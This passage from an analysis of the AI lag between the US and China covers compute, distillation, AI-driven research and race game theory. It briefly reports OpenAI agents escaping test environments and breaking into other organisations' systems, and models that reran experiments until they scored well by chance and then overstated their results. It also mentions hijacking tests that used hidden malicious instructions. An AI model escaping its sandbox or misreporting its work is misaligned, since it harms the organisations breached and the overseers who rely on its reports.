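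CAISI's July tests included the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which is two months older than GLM-5.2. On a test of writing software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Axios reports that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and beat it in a general ranking. Many buyers would accept performance slightly behind the latest models at such prices.

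Test scores measure reliability less well. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake in 82% of attempts, but at 97% per step, that drops to 54%. Two models can therefore look alike on short questions and differ greatly on long jobs. Businesses also care about security. CAISI tried to hijack models with malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents, and GLM-5.2 resisted better than other open-weight models but worse than the closed American ones.

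Unreleased models and reliability probably make the American lead larger than the public figures suggest, while price makes it matter less to customers.

### Why nine times the compute buys only months

The earlier formula turns a compute advantage of 9 to 1 into a lag of 2.4 years, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. But it assumes that matching a given model always takes the same amount of compute. In fact developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same result. If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, and both countries learn the new methods at once, the lag becomes

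t = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

where R is the leader's advantage in compute and g is its yearly growth in both countries. The values of a below are illustrations.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Lag at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 months |
| Twofold | 16 months |
| Threefold | 13 months |
| Fivefold | 10 months |

Cheaper methods can therefore account for more than half of the difference between a lag of years and a lag of months. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. Zhipu's page for its previous model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2 and reports that it more than doubled the older model's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. A trailing developer can evidently improve its models a lot without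 paying for a new pre-training run.

#### How fast methods spread

Chinese developers learn many American methods after a delay because American companies keep them secret. At a threefold yearly improvement, a six-month delay in learning each method would add only about three months to the lag. But followers can also skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be dead ends. If that halved the compute a Chinese developer needed, it would cut the lag by about four months.

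#### How companies use their chips

Compute is split among rival companies in both the US and China, so the American split explains less of the small gap between their models than it seems to. The largest American developer still has perhaps 7 to 10 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one.

American companies also have far more paying customers and need chips to serve them. If the American leader used 60% of its compute to serve customers and its Chinese rival used 30%, an overall advantage of 9 to 1 would shrink to about 5 to 1 for research. That would shorten the lag by around three months. But Egypt Independent quotes Justin Lin of Alibaba as saying that American companies put massive compute into next-generation research while his own side is "relatively stretched thin". Without figures for how each company divides its chips, this explanation for the small gap remains a guess.

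### Distillation

Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot did this using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the practice as a Chinese campaign to make up for a shortage of compute.

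Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a "widely accepted industry technique" and that American companies have recast it as a security threat. Distillation is common, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but that doesn't answer the allegation that Chinese companies obtained the answers through fraudulent accounts.

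#### How much it explains

At 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, sixteen million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, a small amount compared with the trillions that developers use to pre-train large models. But post-training needs far fewer examples, and a stronger model's answers could help a great deal there.

The best evidence that American safeguards against distillation help comes from the Chinese side. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. An anonymous person familiar with the matter said that improvements in these safeguards were part of the reason.

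Kimi K3's uneven results are less convincing evidence. The Decoder argues that K3's weakness in cybersecurity supports the allegations against Moonshot. If American companies block answers about hacking, a distilled model would have less to copy and could be expected to be weak in that area. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was relatively stronger in cybersecurity, where it matched a four-month-old American model, than overall, where it matched a six-month-old one. Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less for hacking.

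Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and gives more weight to their quick releases. As a rough check, the formula predicts a lag of 13 months at a threefold yearly improvement. The public lag is about two to eight months, or five to 11 after allowing for slower American releases. The adjusted lag is therefore two to eight months shorter than predicted, and that difference comes from distillation, skipped experiments and everything else combined. Distillation could shorten the lag by several months, but it is unlikely to account for most of the difference between the lag that testers measure and the two years or more that the compute ratio implies.

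tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China could do with its own chips, people and data from what it takes from the United States. They count distillation in the second group, along with smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

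### Could the lag grow to nine months?

In 2026 it became harder for Chinese developers to distill American models and to rent chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began coordinating against distillation, the White House issued a memorandum on it, and both houses of Congress took up bills. In November the Commerce Department's rule on rented chips took effect.

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a 27 November analysis for Tom's Hardware, Ahmed (2026) estimated that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, citing export controls, the distillation crackdown and the state of Chinese chip technology. How alarming that would be for China depends on the baseline, because nine months is more than twice Epoch AI's average of four months but only one month more than the eight that CAISI measured in April.

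Reports from inside the companies make a figure of that size plausible. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Cornelißen (2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*) calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027, and cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3. A six-month delay would leave a developer that was three months behind nine months behind.

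Other companies are slowing too. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028.

Losing rented chips would matter less for China as a whole than it does for Moonshot. Rented chips supply about a quarter of Chinese AI compute, and by the formula, losing all of them would add less than two months to the lag. The lag would therefore reach nine months only if the distillation curbs also worked, or if the best Chinese developers depended on foreign chips far more than the rest of the industry. Delays to the largest models also make the loss look larger than it is, because developers can keep improving the models they already have. For example, Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in the same week that news of the company's delay came out.

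### The forecast in "Why America Wins"

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario put China three to six months behind through 2028. Epoch AI's average of four months and the Artificial Analysis figure of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 fall within that range, and the cyber estimates are near its upper end. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is below the range on the Artificial Analysis index, at 2.2 months, but above it on CAISI's measure, at eight months. RAND's prediction that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025 was less accurate.

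Scott Alexander's reasoning holds up less well than his estimate of the lag. He assumed that China would pool its chips and so narrow the compute ratio between the largest American and Chinese projects to between 1.5 and 2, but this did not happen. Under the formula that accounts for more efficient methods, his ratio gives a lag of two to four months, while the actual ratio gives about a year. The lag stayed small anyway, so Chinese developers must have benefited more than he assumed from more efficient methods, the outputs of American models, or both.

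The scenario also concerned each side's best models, including unreleased ones. If American companies hold models back about three months longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is probably already at or above the top of the forecast range. Effective curbs on distillation and rented chips would increase the lag further.

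## Whether AI doing AI research would widen the lead

The gap of two to eight months between the best American and Chinese models could grow if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic argues that as models do more of the research, an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this effect as an unpredictable factor. A company with more chips can run more AI researchers than its rivals, so its lead could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

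Experts disagree about how strong the effect will be. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025. Some observers expect AI research to be fully automated and progress to accelerate rapidly, while others see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

### The feedback loop

A developer uses some of its chips to run AI systems that propose ideas, write code and analyse results, and others to run the experiments that test those ideas. The ideas that work go into the next model, which is then better at research. Experiments already use most of AI companies' compute, according to Epoch AI.

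More chips help twice, because they supply both researchers and experiments. But research speed does not rise in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If their models were equally good, the American developer's research would go about 1.9 times as fast. If speed rises as compute to the power a, then

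3.5^a = 1.9, so a = ln(1.9) / ln(3.5) ≈ 0.5

Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer needs four times the compute to double its speed. If the American leader has 7 to 10 times as much compute as the largest Chinese developer, as the leasing figures suggested, its research would go about three times as fast.

### How copying limits the lead

Suppose the two developers start level and nothing leaks between them. While the follower does one year of research, the leader does 1.9 years' worth, so its lead grows by 0.9 years, the time the follower would need at its own speed to reach where the leader is now.

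Testers instead usually measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. By that measure, the lead grows by just under six months a year, because the leader made the same progress in less time.

If the follower can copy everything after a fixed delay, the lag that testers measure can't exceed the delay:

| Years since the two were level | Lag with no copying | Lag if copying takes 12 months | Lag if copying takes 6 months |
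|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 11 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |

A copying delay of about six months fits the past few years much better than the second column does. American developers have had far more compute than Chinese ones for years, yet testers in 2026 found Chinese models two to eight months behind.

Such a delay is also realistic. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

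Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy the results.

The gap in ability between the leader's and the follower's models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If AI made the leader's research 25 times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as twelve and a half years did before. A follower still six months behind might then have models far less capable than the leader's in a cyberattack or a weapons programme.

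### Why experiments slow the loop

The AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as much research labour would make research 25 times faster if the chips for experiments stayed fixed. If speed rises as a power of labour, the exponent is ln(25) / ln(1,000), or about 0.47.

That is close to the exponent in Parrack's estimate, but the two measure different things. The AI Futures Project increased labour alone, while extra compute can buy both labour and experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, shows why this matters:

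software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If two developers employ equally many human researchers and one has 3.5 times the compute, its research goes about 1.8 times as fast (3.5^0.45). But if AI systems do all the work, and their number also rises with compute, the exponents for compute and researchers add up to 1, and the leader's research goes 3.5 times as fast. Automation could make the same chip advantage produce a larger lead in research speed. The 3.5 is an upper limit, since each additional researcher adds less when many work in parallel.

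At the other extreme, compute alone might limit progress, so labour would add nothing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses that assumption, which rules out runaway acceleration from software alone. AI systems doing research would then add little to the lead, and the leader would keep only the advantage its chips already give it.

### Evidence that the loop has begun

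METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed evidence in November 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

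The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

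A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI helps researchers much more than twofold, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
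2. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12-fold, close to the last figure. But people tend to overestimate such gains, and Cotra calls her own number very uncertain.

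A smaller METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. In Greenblatt's model, that much extra labour would make progress about 1.4 times as fast. A lead in models could therefore add to a lead in chips, but only while the follower's researchers can't use the better model. When an American company sells its best model to the public, Chinese researchers can often find a way to use it.

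#### Other explanations for the acceleration

Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips would account for part of the acceleration. This would be worse for Chinese developers than METR's account, since they can download capable AI models but can't easily get more chips.

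In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that a single change in training sped up AI progress. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic was only catching up with a method OpenAI already had, the acceleration is a one-time gain that Chinese developers could also make. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account, finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models.

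Public benchmarks can't settle whether AI doing AI research would widen the lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP) noted that, as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent acceleration across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. If so, the American lead could be growing without showing up in comparisons of public models.

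#### Pretraining loss

OpenAI supplied a second kind of evidence in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers refine the model, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

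This is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once, so the loss would drop sharply even if AI had contributed nothing.

Capability indexes also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning.

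METR's assessment of Anthropic is the better evidence. Based on it, AI is probably already speeding up research at one leading American company, though outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

### What AI researchers still can't do

Speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a training method on their own. Epoch chose a recent human invention, self-distillation policy optimisation, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to beat a strong existing method. Neither model had seen self-distillation policy optimisation.

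Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for slower training. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Researchers who use such systems have to check everything, which uses up some of the time saved.

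The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but the models still did not fully match it. So AI systems doing research have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out. Epoch tested only one invention and expects models to improve quickly.

The newest models score higher than earlier ones on many benchmarks but still fall short of good employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

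These results are compatible with METR's. A company can double its pace with assistants that write code and run experiments while humans choose the questions and catch the mistakes. But as long as humans have to do this work, the number and skill of a country's researchers matter, and the leading country can substitute its extra chips for researchers only up to a point.

### What could keep the lead from growing

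#### Harder problems

If each advance takes twice as much research as the last, a leader that has always done 1.9 times as much research as the follower will stay about one advance ahead (log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.9), however long the contest lasts. The gap in ability will widen only if better models speed up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. IFP mentions two possible limits: there may be too little data, and gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work.

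#### Acceleration in China

Chinese developers can automate their research too, using their own models or American ones. If a Chinese developer is six months behind when American research doubles in speed, and its own research doubles in speed six months later, the gap in ability will have grown from six months of progress at the old pace to twelve. The Chinese developer can cover that distance in six months at the new pace, so it is still six months behind even though the gap in ability has doubled.

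Whether Chinese research speeds up as much depends on chips. Epoch AI reports that Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. No outside evaluator appears to have had the kind of access to a Chinese developer that METR had to Anthropic, so nobody can directly compare how much AI is speeding up research in the two countries.

#### Safety failures

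A leader that automates its research quickly may also have to stop more often. During 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and several other organisations. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. At Parrack's research speeds, a leader that stops for three months needs another 3.3 months to restore its earlier lead.

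If an accident leads one American company to pause, the United States loses less ground when another American developer is close behind. Chinese developers could also have such accidents, particularly if they hurry to catch up.

#### Stolen weights

Theft could remove the lead faster than anything else. A model's weights are a file that can fit on a portable drive. DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 trillion parameters, for example, would take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model would get the full result of the developer's computing and research, whereas distillation passes on only part of a model's ability.

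Parrack writes that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that AI companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state. IFP wants the US government to help write security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because people carry them in their heads. The AI Futures Project warns that very strict security would slow the leader down. If a company moved its researchers to an isolated base and took away their phones, many would quit.

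Stealing a model doesn't give the thief the chips to run it on. Right after a theft, the two sides would have equally good models, but the side with 3.5 times the compute would still do research about 1.9 times as fast. If China stole the best model once a year, the American lead would grow to as much as 0.9 years between thefts and fall to zero after each one. If the last theft came just before the decisive period, China would enter that period level with the United States.

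## How a lead changes the incentives to race

Theft could erase a lead, but even without theft, a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to use the extra time. An American developer that is six months ahead could spend those months on testing or press on for fear that a rival will overtake it. Economists and political scientists study this choice with game theory, in which each competitor decides how careful to be, knowing that its rivals are doing the same. Most of their models support the sixth premise, that the size of the lead changes how hard each side races, but in some of them a larger lead makes the race more dangerous.

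### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

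A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader whose caution is s, the follower has to cut its own caution to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe win. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e) × s. The follower will hold back as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first. The most caution the leader can afford is therefore

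s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1.

In the model, Δ is the lead relative to the speed a team gains by dropping all precautions. Converting it to months requires an assumption, used here purely for illustration, that full precautions add a year to development. The table gives the risk of disaster for leads of two and eight months, the ends of the range testers found between American and Chinese models in 2026.

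| Enmity | Two-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 58% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 17% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% |

At an enmity of 0.8, a team with an eight-month lead can set its caution at 0.83. The follower could overtake it only by cutting its own caution to 0.17, and would do no better by taking that risk than by letting the leader win. With a two-month lead, the leader has to cut its caution to 0.21. The resulting risks of disaster are so high because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

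Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so the leader worries only about its closest rival. That could change if enmities differed. Under the formula, the leader can afford a caution of 0.83 against an American rival that is two months behind with an enmity of 0.2, but only 0.63 against a Chinese rival that is six months behind with an enmity of 0.8. The more distant rival would then determine how cautious the leader can be, because that rival has more to fear from losing.

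### What the teams know about each other

The model also gives the risk when teams know less. The table shows two examples, each with two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
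| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team then gains little from being slightly less cautious but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner will have taken large risks only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take more risks if they learn that their capabilities are close.

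Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but this is not always true. In the second example, which has less enmity and a smaller range of capabilities, the race is safer when each team knows the other's position than when it knows only its own. American and Chinese developers are somewhere between those two levels of knowledge, since outsiders test the public models but not the best internal ones.

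The highest score always wins in this model, though real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the side with the higher score only a better chance of winning. If it is ahead by d, its chance is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

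In one model of a technology race, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in caution improves a competitor's odds of winning by more. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In a plotted example with an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6. The modelers expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. Publishing the size of the American lead could therefore make the race safer for years and then more dangerous just before the decisive period.

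Secrecy has its own dangers, as the missile race of the 1950s illustrates. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961, it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model independently.

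They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, both sides invest less in caution, since neither gets the full benefit of its own restraint. This case seems closer to AI, where a trailing developer could also lose control of a system. An American lead would then do less to prevent a disaster than it does in the basic model.

#### Seeing a rival stop

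Knowing whether a rival has stopped has a different effect from knowing how far ahead it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed and can each stop permanently at any time. The risk of a disaster that would ruin both does not fall as the technology advances, and usually rises. A firm keeps going as long as advancing would raise its profits by a larger percentage, if its rival stood still, than the risk of disaster. For example, it continues if another month would raise its profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of ruin.

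Once the risk exceeds the gain, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. But both may race on until disaster is certain if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably a type that never stops.

Faster detection can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each side loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. The model has no leader, so it can't show what a head start would change. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. If so, the two countries' ability to verify a pause matters as much as their willingness to pause.

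### When the follower gambles

In the basic model, a wide lead makes the leader more careful, and the follower loses. Later models let the follower take risks to try to win. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they have learned to make it safer. A moderately hostile follower, or one with little capability, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is fairly close behind deploys early, because it might win that way and expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it can hope to win safely. So whether closing the gap increases the danger depends on how hostile the follower is and how far behind it starts.

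The same work finds that safety research can backfire. Suppose the most powerful version of a technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so both states use a weaker version with a 5% chance. If researchers cut the first risk to 15%, both states may switch to the powerful version, tripling the risk they face. This can happen only if the risk had kept them from using the powerful version. If they were already using it, making it safer reduces the danger.

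*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) examines whether states would pause work on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are almost level, both race unless they consider catastrophe bad enough to outweigh the fear of losing. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because the leader's pause gives it a chance. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", and in it the risk of catastrophe comes from the follower.

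Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough. At a 15% risk, if a state thinks catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good (0.85 / 0.15), it would lose on average by racing even if it were certain to win. The result therefore depends heavily on governments' beliefs about the danger, which the model takes as given.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

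The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. When both players had just chosen safely, each step ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis. Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. The experiment is weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, and somewhat better evidence that they copy a reckless rival.

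### If the winner could dominate permanently

In all these models the follower can only race, wait or give up. A real state could also steal the leader's work, sabotage its data centres or threaten war. It has the strongest reason to do so if it expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no other country could resist it afterwards.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence undermine the case for it. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments know this. Such an advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a nuclear power's threat of retaliation. China would therefore have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the system was finished.

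Better security doesn't solve the problem. If spies can get into the American project, China can keep up with it, and if they can't, China may attack. The paper finds only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- It hides its progress, which would be difficult for a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity.
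- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning. But that requires a close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

A wide lead can make a race more dangerous by giving the follower a reason to attack. Suppose a follower counts permanent inferiority as a loss of 100 and expects a loss of 70 from a limited attack, allowing for retaliation and the chance of failure. With an even chance of winning the race, its expected loss from racing is 50, so it keeps racing. If its chance falls to 10%, its expected loss from racing rises to 90 and attacking becomes the better choice.

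The paper also argues that the danger of losing control grows with the military power the race's winner would gain. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and a sudden leap to that level would leave little time to develop safeguards.

#### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the race between the US and China as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In its example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. People who think a race is unavoidable often treat it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

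With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would always be better. Someone who believes their country could control superintelligence and use it to dominate the world will find the second set of payoffs more realistic. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on governments believing that even the winner would be in serious danger.

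The paper concedes that distrust can prevent cooperation. If the United States thought its own superintelligence had a 10% chance of escaping control, but saw a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States held back, it would be rational for the United States to build its own.

#### Doubts about decisive advantage

The strongest replies question whether superintelligence would bring such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It also cites analysts who think spies would soon erase any advantage. If these views are right, a follower has less reason to attack, but the leader also has less reason to race.

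But governments act on what they believe. The same paper warns that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI capabilities are also much harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they would win.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost. The paper divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A follower that wanted to stop its rival from getting AGI would have to act by the time the rival was on the cusp. But CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a clear moment, so a government might not know which phase it was in.

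Pre-emption could come from the United States as well as from China. CNAS wants US officials to simulate how they could block a Chinese AGI project and when they would do so. It also wants them to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, and to open diplomatic channels with China. If American analysts think the United States should plan for theft and intervention, it would be unwise to assume that a trailing China would not do the same.

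### Deterrence by sabotage

A follower's ability to interfere might also keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to derail the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing it, so no country would try. The paper says it is describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

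Under MAIM, a follower doesn't have to match the leader's chips or models as long as it can sabotage them. A large lead would therefore frighten the follower less, but it would also be less useful to the leader, who could not use it to reach superintelligence alone.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but object that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, so better security would make the situation more dangerous.

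Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence also requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what a project is doing and stop it. That may be possible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, since analysts can already estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. But satellite images don't reveal better algorithms, and if AI systems greatly accelerated research, a rival might have only weeks to notice, decide and act. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this deterrence scenario as high, the same as in an American race for dominance, though they think the risk of losing control of AI would be lower.

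Deterrence worked slowly and imperfectly even with nuclear weapons, where each side could recognise an attack. Sabotage of AI training would be harder to recognise, because a run can also fail from an ordinary bug. A government that guessed wrong might retaliate against a country that had done nothing, or fail to notice that a rival had sabotaged its training run.

### When a large lead steadies the contest

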